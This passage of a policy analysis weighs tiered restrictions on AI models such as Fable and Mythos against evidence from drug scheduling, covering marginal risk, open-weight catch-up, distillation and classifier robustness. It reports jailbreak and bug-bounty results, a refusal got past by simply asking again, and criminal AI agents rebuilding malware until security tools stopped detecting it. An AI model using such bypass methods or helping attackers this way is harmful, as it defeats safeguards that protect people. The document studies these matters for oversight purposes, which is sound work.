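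Emergency scheduling is a better comparison. The DEA can act on limited evidence, but it must give 30 days' notice, and its order normally lapses after two years. Thirty days would be too long to wait if criminals were already using a severe jailbreak, and two years is too long for an order restricting an AI model to last. But the government could have published its basic reasons for withdrawing Fable 5 and set an expiry date without delaying the order.

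## Why one model's restrictions depend on the other models available

When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June 2026, it pointed out that eight other models could write the same exploit code. This was an argument about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. A restriction prevents only the harm that a blocked user can't cause with the next best tool. For one blocked attempt:

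harm prevented = harm per success × (chance of success with the restricted model − chance of success with the best substitute)

Suppose a successful cyberattack does $1 million of damage, and an attacker with the restricted model succeeds 30% of the time.

- If the best substitute works 5% of the time, each block prevents $1 million × (0.30 − 0.05) = $250,000 of expected damage.
- If the best substitute works 28% of the time, each block prevents $1 million × (0.30 − 0.28) = $20,000.

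The restricted model is equally dangerous in both cases. The formula assumes that blocked attackers move on to the best substitute. Some will give up or choose a worse tool, so the restriction prevents more harm than the formula predicts.

A legitimate user, such as a security tester, who loses access to one model also loses only what that model does better than the next best tool. A good substitute therefore reduces both the benefit of a restriction and the harm it does to legitimate users.

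### A weaker model from the same developer

The nearest substitute is often another model in the same lineup. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 wrote full exploits a little more than half as often as Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had blocked exploit writing on Fable 5.1 and left Opus 5 unrestricted, an attacker could have switched to Opus 5. If real attacks followed the test results, the block would have prevented less than half of the harm it seemed to prevent.

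Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers, so the real gap is wider. The second probability in the formula depends on what the weaker model will do for an attacker with its safeguards on, or after a jailbreak. A developer therefore can't set each model's safeguards independently, because loosening them on a weaker model also weakens the restriction on the stronger one. Fallback has a similar limit, since restricting Fable does not prevent any harm that Opus can still help with.

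### A rival's model

A developer has no control over what its rivals sell, and all three companies' frameworks allow for this in some way.

OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to back that up. The clause dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that the framework containing it "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

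Google considers other companies' models when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that if similar models with few protections are already public, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Google does not attach OpenAI's conditions to this reasoning, but it concedes that some protections are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes its protections against known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic won't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

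Anthropic can also use marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, which otherwise needs only two executives' approval. But if every competitor with a model capable of automating AI research can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will match them or delay its own model.

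Marginal risk is a flawed guide because every company can use it at the same time to justify leaving its own model unrestricted. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models without safeguards, each giving an attacker a 30% chance of success, and the next best tool gives 5%. Each company can truthfully say that restricting only its own model would prevent nothing, since attackers could use the other. But restricting both models would prevent $250,000 of expected damage per attempt in the example above.

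OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it sets a low minimum because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, raises a related worry in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use Anthropic's rewritten policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

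Fixed baselines give some protection against this problem. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 for its CB-2 threshold. The competitor clauses can therefore change a company's safeguards while the class stays the same.

### An open-weight model

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Users can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't monitor private copies or take them back. An open-weight release therefore permanently improves the substitutes available to attackers, whereas a rival developer might later tighten the safeguards on a closed model.

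In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a lag at the upper end of AISI's 4-to-7-month range for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

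The latest cyber comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out, and the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated networks. Neither completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, although openly available models had become much more capable.

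The lag is somewhat shorter for general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months for the period from January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. This lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

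None of these estimates measures the ability to help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. A cyber restriction may lose much of its value within about half a year, but this evidence doesn't show whether a biology restriction would too.

Safeguards on the open-weight models seem to do little to slow attackers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the comparison. But AISI also reported that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of two earlier open-weight models. When one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a task, the testers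 got past the refusal by asking again.

Price matters too, because an attacker who fails can try again. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts, so an attacker using a cheaper, less capable model can partly make up for its lower success rate by trying more often. This works only if the attempts are independent and the failures go unnoticed. Repeated attempts also won't help if the model lacks a necessary skill, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the simulated network than the more expensive models.

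### How a class goes out of date

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same output from a jailbroken model rates as severe in 2021 and harmless today "because the baseline moved." Patching has also lowered the formula's first term, since Log4Shell attacks now work on fewer systems.

A model's class can also become outdated, as can the rules within it, such as the one that blocks Fable 5 from finding flaws that other models would miss. A restriction that made sense in June could by December stop defenders from doing work that attackers can do with a model they download for free.

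Fixed baselines avoid frequent reclassification, but they make a model's class a worse guide to how much harm a restriction prevents. A model rated High against the tools of 2021 may add almost nothing to the tools of late 2026. To find out, a developer has to keep comparing its older models with new rivals. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, so an open-weight model could catch up with a restricted one between two reports.

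Outdated classes can also be too loose. If a widely used rival model becomes unavailable or gets much better safeguards, the other models on sale add more risk than before.

### Models used together

An attacker can also combine several models instead of substituting one for another. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people could combine models to do harm that none of the models would enable alone. A developer that tests each model separately can therefore correctly conclude that each is safe by itself and still underestimate what someone could do with all of them.

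This makes both terms in the brackets harder to estimate. The best substitute for a restricted model may be a combination of weaker models, or a weaker model combined with the answers the restricted model still gives. A new open-weight model can also make an existing closed model more dangerous by supplying something the closed model does not provide.

Anthropic's risk reports cover all its public models at once, which should help with combinations of those models. Combinations that involve another company's model are harder, because neither company can see the whole conversation and the requests each receives may look harmless. Restrictions on single models can still be useful, since an attacker who has to combine tools may do worse than one with full access to the strongest model. But a low score for one model is weak evidence about the risk from all the models on sale.

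### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can also create substitutes. Companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for such a version if the original was below its High threshold, unless there is reason to think the new model is significantly more capable. A competitor can also distil a model without permission, and Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities this way.

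A copy trained on a model's answers does not inherit the original's safeguards. Blocking answers about cyberattacks keeps them out of the training data, but the copy can still learn general programming skills, which are also useful for attacks. If the copier then publishes the weights, the original developer has helped create a substitute that it can't restrict.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, gives Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack. The attacker must collect roughly 10,000 or more transcripts, and training on them must produce a real improvement in areas such as coding, cyberattacks or biology. To make the transcripts less useful, Anthropic summarises the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase some of the text the larger one writes between steps of a task.

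Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced how much the models improved at coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. The lag estimates do not show how much of the open-weight models' progress comes from distillation, so it is hard to know how much longer better defences would keep restrictions useful.

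### What a delay is worth

The main reason to restrict a closed model, even if open-weight models catch up within months, is that defenders can use those months to fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. The formula leaves this out because it treats the harm per success as fixed. Patching lowers that harm, so a restriction can keep preventing damage after a good substitute is available.

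Fasano and colleagues argue that Project Glasswing worked this way. Its partners had Mythos Preview for about four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits by itself. The flaws the partners found in that time are good evidence that the head start was useful, but they do not show how many attacks it prevented, because some of the flaws might never have attracted an attacker and others may still be unpatched.

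A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. With $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who loaded a malicious page. The method worked against six recent releases.

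How much a head start helps defenders therefore depends on how quickly users install fixes, as well as how quickly defenders find flaws. If software makers publish thousands of fixes and users install them weeks later, attackers with an open-weight model could use the published fixes to find flaws in computers that haven't been updated. Getting fixes installed sooner might protect people more than restricting the strongest model for another month.

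Nobody can send out a patch for a biological threat. If a model reaches CB-2, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to new weapons and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. Governments could take years to act on that advice, so a delay of a few months would achieve much less than in cybersecurity, unless they had begun preparing before the model existed.

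## Whether tiered distribution has reduced harm from drugs

Moving a drug to a stricter class can change how much of it people get legally, how many people it harms, and how many patients go without a treatment they need. Researchers most often measure the legal supply, because pharmacies record the prescriptions they fill. But a drop in prescriptions could mean fewer overdoses, more untreated pain, or both. Some people may also now buy the drug, or a more dangerous one, from a dealer.

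The effect of tiered distribution on harm is hard to measure because regulators usually apply a new rule to a whole country on a single day, which leaves no similar group under the old rule for comparison. Most researchers therefore compare the years before and after the change.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

If deaths from a drug are already falling by 10 a year for reasons unrelated to the law, average annual deaths in the six years after any date will be 60 lower than in the six years before it (6 × 10). A law passed on that date could appear to have reduced deaths even if it had no effect. A useful law can also look harmful. If deaths were rising by 10 a year and a law stopped the rise, average annual deaths would still be higher after the law than before it.

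An interrupted time series reduces this problem. Researchers fit a line to the months before the rule, extend it into the months afterwards, and compare it with what happened:

outcome = starting level + (old trend × time) + jump when the rule begins + (change in trend × time since the rule began)

The first two terms estimate what would have happened without the rule, and the last two estimate the rule's effect. These estimates are valid only if the old trend would have continued without the rule. If a second policy or a cheaper street drug arrived in the same month, the estimated effect of the rule would include the effect of that change too. Better studies also track something the rule should not have affected, such as deaths from other drugs.

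### Paracetamol packs in Britain

In September 1998 Britain limited packs of paracetamol (acetaminophen) to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. It also restricted aspirin so that people would not switch to it.

In England and Wales, paracetamol poisoning killed an average of 212 people a year in the six years before pack sizes were limited and 154 a year in the six years after. Yet *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan and colleagues, 2007) found little evidence that the limits had caused the drop. *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (Buckley and Gunnell, 2007) conceded that readers might find this puzzling. Morgan and colleagues compared the drop with trends in other fatal poisonings, and a general decline in poisoning deaths could account for much of it.

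*Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a later study of Scottish hospital data, credits the rules with large reductions in deaths and liver transplants between 1998 and 2009. But according to *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol*, some commentators dispute the benefits in England and Wales, and researchers found none in Scotland. In 2001, Ireland set stricter limits of 12 tablets in shops and 24 in pharmacies. Calls to its poisons centre suggested that overdoses became smaller over the next two years.

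Pack limits could plausibly help because smaller packs leave less of the drug in the house during a crisis. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* describes interviews with people who reached hospital after an overdose. Most had thought about it only very briefly, and they had often taken tablets already at home. If this explanation is right, the limits would make overdoses less severe but not much rarer. Overdoses have remained common, and hospitals in England saw an estimated 50,000 cases a year involving paracetamol alone between 2004 and 2024.

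The limits probably saved lives, though the number is uncertain. They are a small inconvenience to legitimate users, who can still buy a pack for a headache. Australia introduced pack limits in February 2025, but it is too early to evaluate them fully, according to *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* (2026).

### Codeine in Australia

Australians could buy low-dose codeine from a pharmacist without a prescription until February 2018. After the government made it prescription-only, calls to poison centres fell by 50.8% and hospitalizations by 53%, according to *Over-the-Counter Drug Misuse and Dependence*, a review of public health ethics. Use of other drugs that cause dependence did not rise.

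These are simple percentage changes, so they have the weakness described above. Still, a trend would have to be very steep to halve poisonings soon after a rule took effect. The lack of switching to other addictive drugs makes the result more encouraging.

Some people who had bought codeine over the counter went to a doctor for it instead. *Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids* (Cangadis‐Douglass, Xia and colleagues, 2024) analysed records from 464 general practices in the state of Victoria. In the month after the change, doctors prescribed codeine to an additional 76 people per 10,000. Others seem to have moved to milder painkillers. *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use* (Maher, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) cites early studies that found higher sales of paracetamol and ibuprofen. These may be a good substitute for someone with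 occasional back pain, but the rule adds the time and cost of a doctor's appointment for anyone whose pain does not respond to them.

### Hydrocodone in the United States

Legal supply fell quickly after the DEA moved hydrocodone combination products to Schedule II in October 2014, which ended refills. Walley (2016), in *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products*, summarizes a study of a national pharmacy database. Prescriptions for these products fell by 22% and the number of tablets by 16% in the 12 months after the change, compared with the 12 months before. Prescriptions for other opioid combinations rose by 4.9%, offsetting only a small part of the drop. The study did not report whether doctors had switched patients to opioids sold without a second painkiller.

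The number of prescriptions fell more than the number of tablets, so the average prescription must have grown by about 8% (0.84 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 1.08). Doctors who can't authorize a refill have a reason to prescribe more at the start. Michigan OPEN's *Association of Hydrocodone Schedule Change with Opioid Prescriptions Following Surgery* reports the same pattern in surgical patients, whose first prescriptions grew by the equivalent of about seven hydrocodone tablets. Some of these patients probably took home more opioids than they needed because of a rule meant to reduce the supply.

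Evidence on overdoses is much thinner. Usmani's systematic review, *Effects of hydrocodone rescheduling on opioid use outcomes*, found limited information on deaths and abuse in the studies it covered. One study of harm used a 20% sample of people aged 65 and over in Medicare's drug plans, more than 2.5 million people each year (Kuo and colleagues, 2018, *Opioid Prescriptions in Older Medicare Beneficiaries After the 2014 Federal Rescheduling*). Opioid use fell, but opioid-related hospitalizations rose by 24% between 2013 and 2015 among patients with no recorded opioid prescription. Kuo told Medical Xpress (2018) that the rise might reflect more illegal use. Because the study compared hospitalizations in only those two years, it cannot separate the effect of rescheduling from the spread of heroin and illicit fentanyl over the same period.

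*Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids* (Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2018) had a better comparison, because it also tracked sales from other countries and sales of other drugs. It used customer feedback to estimate sales on 31 darknet markets between September 2013 and July 2016. By the end, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of drug sales by US vendors, about double the 6.7% that the earlier trend predicted. The study found no similar rise in prescription opioids sold from other countries, or in sedatives, steroids and stimulants sold from the United States. Fentanyl went from the least purchased of four prescription opioids to the second most purchased.

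Growth in darknet trade as a whole doesn't easily explain that pattern. But the researchers had only about a year of data from before the change, and they measured shares of sales rather than amounts. Some customers may have been new users rather than patients who had lost a prescription. The study is good evidence that illegal supply grew to meet demand, but it doesn't show how many people switched or how many died.

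Beheshti (2023), in *The Impact of Opioids on the Labor Market*, compared different parts of the United States, not just the periods before and after hydrocodone was rescheduled. Areas where hydrocodone prescribing fell most had relative gains in employment, which suggests that rescheduling helped some people. They also had faster growth in drug-related arrests. Rescheduling could have had both effects if it kept some people from becoming dependent but pushed others, who were already dependent, towards illegal drugs.

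### Cancer patients and the hydrocodone rule

People with cancer are a useful group for studying lost legitimate use, because the rescheduling of hydrocodone was not meant to keep it from them. In *Pain-Related Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations Following Hydrocodone Rescheduling*, Shen, Ikram and colleagues (2026) followed 52,371 Medicare patients with metastatic lung cancer. The share who received hydrocodone fell from 39.4% to 29.5%. The share who received any opioid fell only from 62.9% to 59.5%, as more patients took alternatives such as tramadol.

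The same study shows how much an earlier trend can affect a before-and-after comparison. The share of patients with an emergency visit recorded as cancer pain within a year of diagnosis rose from 5.3% before the change to 8.0% afterwards, an increase of 2.7 percentage points. After accounting for the earlier trend, the researchers estimated that the rate a year after the rule began was 1.2 points higher than it would otherwise have been. Hospital admissions for cancer pain rose by a similar amount.

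Even the smaller estimate is uncertain. When the researchers counted a wider range of pain diagnoses, they found no significant change. Hospitals also switched to new diagnostic codes in October 2015, and doctors may have become more likely to record cancer as the cause of a patient's pain. Adjusting for the switch left the immediate jump about the same but made the later increase less certain.

Results on prescribing also differ between groups of patients. *Hydrocodone Rescheduling and Opioid Prescribing Disparities in Breast Cancer Patients* reports that hydrocodone use was already declining, dropped sharply when the rule began, and then continued to decline at about the old rate, which is consistent with a one-time effect. But *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management*, a study of lung cancer patients near the end of life, found a steady decline with no significant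 break when the rule began in October 2014. Someone who compared only the averages before and after the rule would have attributed both declines to it.

### OxyContin and heroin

In August 2010, Purdue Pharma reformulated OxyContin, its long-acting form of the opioid oxycodone, to make the pill harder to crush for snorting or injecting. This did not change the drug's class, but it is a well-known case in which people switched to a more dangerous drug.

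Overdoses involving prescription opioids fell after measures like this one, while heroin deaths rose. Heroin deaths were already rising nationally by 2010, so it is more useful to compare states. If the new pill pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have grown most in states where the most people had misused the old one. *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review of clinical evidence, reports that they did.

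Some researchers, including Freeman and Simon, consider it well established that people substitute illegal opioids for prescription ones. But *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes the evidence on new laws and reformulated pills as mixed, and cites research that dates the shift to heroin before 2010. Heroin had also become cheaper. One estimate in *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* puts the inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram at $1,368 in 1993 and $688 in 2008.

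Cheaper heroin alone can't explain why deaths rose most in the states with the most OxyContin misuse, unless dealers also expanded fastest there. They may have, since those states had the most potential customers. More likely, the effects of cheap heroin and the new pill reinforced each other, because someone who is dependent on a drug and suddenly can't use it is more likely to switch if a strong substitute is cheap and nearby.

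### Pregnancies under iPLEDGE

iPLEDGE makes patients who can get pregnant take a test before each month's supply of isotretinoin, but some still become pregnant during treatment. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* (2025) counts more than 4,600 reported pregnancies in the United States between 2006 and 2017. The yearly rate peaked at 0.65% in the programme's first year and then settled between 0.3% and 0.5%.

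Reviews disagree about whether iPLEDGE improved on SMART, the programme it replaced. The 2025 paper reports no significant reduction in fetal exposure. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes a significant reduction, citing a study in Kaiser Permanente's California health system. That study covered 9,912 courses of treatment under the two programmes and found 29 exposed pregnancies. If each programme had covered half the courses, the pregnancies would have had to split about 21 to 8 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A study of that size could easily miss a reduction of a third.

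Canada provides a rough comparison because its pregnancy prevention programme is voluntary. A study of 59,271 female patients in four provinces found 3.1 to 6.2 pregnancies per 1,000 users during treatment, depending on the definition of pregnancy (*Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*). The American rate after the first year works out at 3 to 5 per 1,000. The two countries count differently, and the American figure depends on people reporting pregnancies, which some surely don't, so the true American rate is probably higher.

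Both comparisons are between one prevention programme and another, and nobody has a modern comparison with unrestricted sale, so the evidence doesn't show that the controls are useless. But there is little sign that iPLEDGE's extra requirements achieved much more than a looser system did. After the programme began, the use of contraceptives alongside isotretinoin rose only slightly, and only at first. The requirements also had a drawback. Isotretinoin prescriptions fell, and because severe acne can leave permanent scars, some patients who gave up or started late may have lost a lifelong benefit.

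### Fentanyl for patients who could not safely take it

The FDA has approved certain fast-acting fentanyl products only for cancer patients who are already used to opioids. In anyone else, these products can fatally slow breathing. From March 2012, a REMS required doctors and pharmacists to take training and enroll, and patients to sign a form about the risks.

*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) draws on 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the programme, obtained through a freedom of information request. After a year, more than 85% of the doctors and pharmacists surveyed knew that patients without opioid tolerance should not take the drugs. But at four years, insurance claims showed no sign of tolerance in 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%). A year later the figure ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product.

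The survey may overstate what doctors know, since only about 6% of those invited took part before it closed. Insurance claims can also overstate misuse, because a patient who paid cash for earlier opioids would appear never to have taken any. But even if that error were large, thousands of people would still have been taking a drug that could kill them.

The manufacturers ran the programme and were responsible for finding doctors who broke its rules. From the second year on, their monitoring recorded no prescriptions to patients without opioid tolerance, and they reported removing no doctors for such prescriptions. The FDA had also weakened one of the checks. Doctors originally signed a statement that "My patient is opioid tolerant." After some doctors and the manufacturers complained that this limited clinical judgment, the FDA changed it to a statement that the doctor understood what opioid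 tolerance meant.

Rollman and colleagues had no figures from before the REMS, so they could show that it missed its goal but not whether it helped. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) examines prescribing before and after the REMS began, using an interrupted time series of Medicare prescriptions from 2010 to 2014 with all opioids as a comparison.

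| Measure | Trend before | Change at the start of the REMS | Trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-acting fentanyl prescriptions | Down 1.0% a month | Down 26.7% | Up 2.0% a month |
| Share of first prescriptions going to patients without known tolerance | No clear trend | Down 22.5% | Down 2.0% a month |
| Share of prescriptions going to patients without cancer | Down 0.3% a month | No clear change | No clear change in trend |
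| All opioid prescriptions | No clear trend | No clear change | Down 0.4% a month |

The REMS therefore seems to have done some good. About 30% of first prescriptions had gone to patients without known tolerance, and that share then fell over time. The 30% figure is lower than the one in the manufacturers' analysis partly because Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their opioid use was high enough in any of several periods before the first fentanyl prescription.

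Total prescribing returned to its old level even though fewer doctors were writing prescriptions, which suggests that the paperwork discouraged occasional prescribers while the rest prescribed more. Over the whole period, 72% of prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year.

### Whether the FDA can tell if a REMS works

The HHS Office of Inspector General has examined this question twice. Its first report, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* (2013), covered manufacturers' assessments of 49 REMS. The FDA had judged that only seven of the 49 met all their goals, and it had no reliable method for measuring whether a REMS worked. Nearly half the assessments left out information the FDA had asked for.

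Seven years later, HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) covered the fentanyl programme and a lighter one for long-acting opioids. The lighter programme mainly offered doctors voluntary training, and the FDA could not tell whether it had reduced overdoses or addiction. The agency lacked data from before the programme began and couldn't separate its effect from that of other government action on opioids. Manufacturers also repeatedly missed their targets for training doctors. The FDA was often so slow to review an assessment that the next one was due before the manufacturers could respond.

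In 2018 the FDA changed the lighter programme's goal and began measuring training instead of trying to measure harm. This made success easier to demonstrate but much less informative, because many doctors in the fentanyl programme had passed the knowledge survey while patients without tolerance kept getting the drug.

The inspector general closed the last recommendations from both reports in March 2025. Two of them asked the FDA to seek more power over manufacturers, which the FDA could satisfy just by asking for it. In April 2024, the inspector general had closed another recommendation, that the FDA use a new registry of fentanyl patients to watch for unsafe prescribing. The registry should produce better evidence than surveys because it tracks what happens to patients.

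Researchers may eventually learn from clozapine what happens when the FDA removes strict controls. If the REMS was protecting patients, more cases of severe neutropenia should be caught too late, but if it was mainly an obstacle, prescribing should rise without that increase. The FDA stopped enforcing the central check years before it ended the programme in June 2025, so a study that compared outcomes before and after that date would count years of weak enforcement as full control and would probably underestimate the effect.

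### What separates the controls that worked

The most promising results come from paracetamol and codeine, where the rules changed what anyone could buy. A shop can follow a pack limit without judging customers or relying on them to tell the truth. The fentanyl programme instead relied on doctors to apply what they had learned, and on companies that earned money from each prescription to report the doctors who didn't.

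However, mandatory checks are not enough by themselves. Pharmacists can't dispense isotretinoin without approval from iPLEDGE, yet iPLEDGE seems to have prevented few more pregnancies than the programme before it. A negative test shows that a patient isn't pregnant that day, but preventing a pregnancy depends on what the patient does over the following month. A pack limit acts more directly, because it reduces the amount of a drug available for a deadly overdose.

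The effect of a control also depends on how hard people will look for a substitute. Someone in a brief crisis may take whatever is in the house, so a small obstacle can save a life. People who are dependent on an opioid will look further, and in the United States after 2010 they could find heroin and fentanyl. Codeine in Australia only partly fits this explanation, because some regular buyers were surely dependent on it, yet the use of other addictive drugs did not rise. Those buyers may have had milder dependence, easier access to a doctor, or fewer dealers nearby.

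There are too few cases to know which of these differences mattered most, and the rules differed in many other ways. The evidence for the apparent successes is no stronger than the evidence for the failures. Regulators could have learned more by introducing a rule in some regions a few months before others and comparing the regions during those months.

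## What is known about harm prevented and work blocked by AI tiers

To measure how much harm tiering prevents, researchers would need to compare how often people misuse a model under strict safeguards with how often they misuse an equally capable model under loose ones. They would also need to count the attackers who switched to another model after being blocked. None of the evidence below includes that comparison. Most of it comes from Anthropic, which tests its own safeguards and publishes a selection of the misuse it catches.

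Comparing misuse rates between Fable and Mythos would not isolate the effect of Fable's safeguards, although the two models share weights. Anthropic vets the direct users of Mythos, so Mythos could have a lower misuse rate than Fable even if Fable's safeguards worked very well.

### How well the classifiers hold up

Fable's cyber classifiers miss very little when nobody tries to get past them. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked 100% of offensive tasks in tests without bypass attempts. Fable 5.1 got the highest possible score on Anthropic's own test of how many harmful cyber requests the classifiers flag. Since Anthropic defined the categories and built the test, that score mainly shows that the classifiers follow its policy.

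Fable 5.1 is no more cautious than weaker models when tested without classifiers or added instructions. It responded harmlessly to 94.67% of clearly harmful prompts on many subjects, compared with 96.34% for Opus 5 and 96.67% for Sonnet 5. Fable's stricter treatment of dangerous requests therefore depends on what Anthropic adds to the model.

Testers have also tried to break the safeguards. In the table below, a universal jailbreak is one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The results for Fable 5 come from SC Media, and those for Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic.

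| Test | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty, Fable 5 | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, but two that worked on particular, simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty, Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Britain's AISI, Fable 5 | About two days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some multi-step actions |
| Trajectory Labs, Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
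| 10a Labs, Fable 5.1 | More than 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, Fable 5.1 | 24 pieces of flawed code and 200 risky questions | No working exploit, and useful answers to two questions |

AISI's result is the most worrying. Its testers needed only a few hours to get answers about finding and exploiting software flaws, and an intelligence service could spend months on the same problem. The testers did not complete a long attack, but Anthropic acknowledged that they had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. AISI cautioned that its results were interim and that the time its testers took did not measure how Fable's safeguards compared with others.

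The closest thing to a comparison between tiers is a test in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to make a model do something harmful. According to SC Media, the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The tenfold difference suggests that Fable 5's stricter safeguards made misuse much harder, although the models also differ in other ways and many of the tasks were very simple. Someone blocked on Fable 5 could have done many of the simple tasks with Opus 4.8.

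In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions with Fable 5.1, the testers ended up with an exploit, but only with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results unaided. If so, Fable gave the testers no uplift, but Anthropic did not report testing this.

A long search that finds no universal jailbreak can still miss narrower ones. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards by the week of its launch, despite the hours of bug hunting beforehand. Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use one on a large scale. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades."

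### Which models real attackers used

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and attempts at biological misuse. The operators used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found only one case involving Fable or Mythos-class models, which was illicit distillation.

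This is consistent with the strict safeguards working, but there are other explanations. Fable 5 was on sale for only about a quarter of the period, for three days in June and the two months after its return. It also cost more than the other models, and investigators may need weeks to uncover an operation. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and did not publish how many it found per million users of each model. It is also unclear how Anthropic would count an attacker who sent a request to Fable and got an answer from Opus.

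The cases do show that people can do serious damage with less restricted models. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work when suspected members of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

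Anthropic argues that people worry too much about AI writing exploits and too little about AI speeding up every other stage of an attack, such as choosing targets and sorting stolen data. If that is right, tiers based on models' most advanced abilities miss much of the harm, because a mid-priced model may be good enough to sort a terabyte of stolen files.

Some of the attacks may also predate strict cyber safeguards on any Claude model, because Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had no classifiers that blocked cyber requests. Anthropic could compare misuse of Opus before and after it introduced such classifiers, but its threat report does not include this comparison. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether attackers used weaker models because of the safeguards on Fable or because they never needed Fable.

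### Attacks that came through the fallback model

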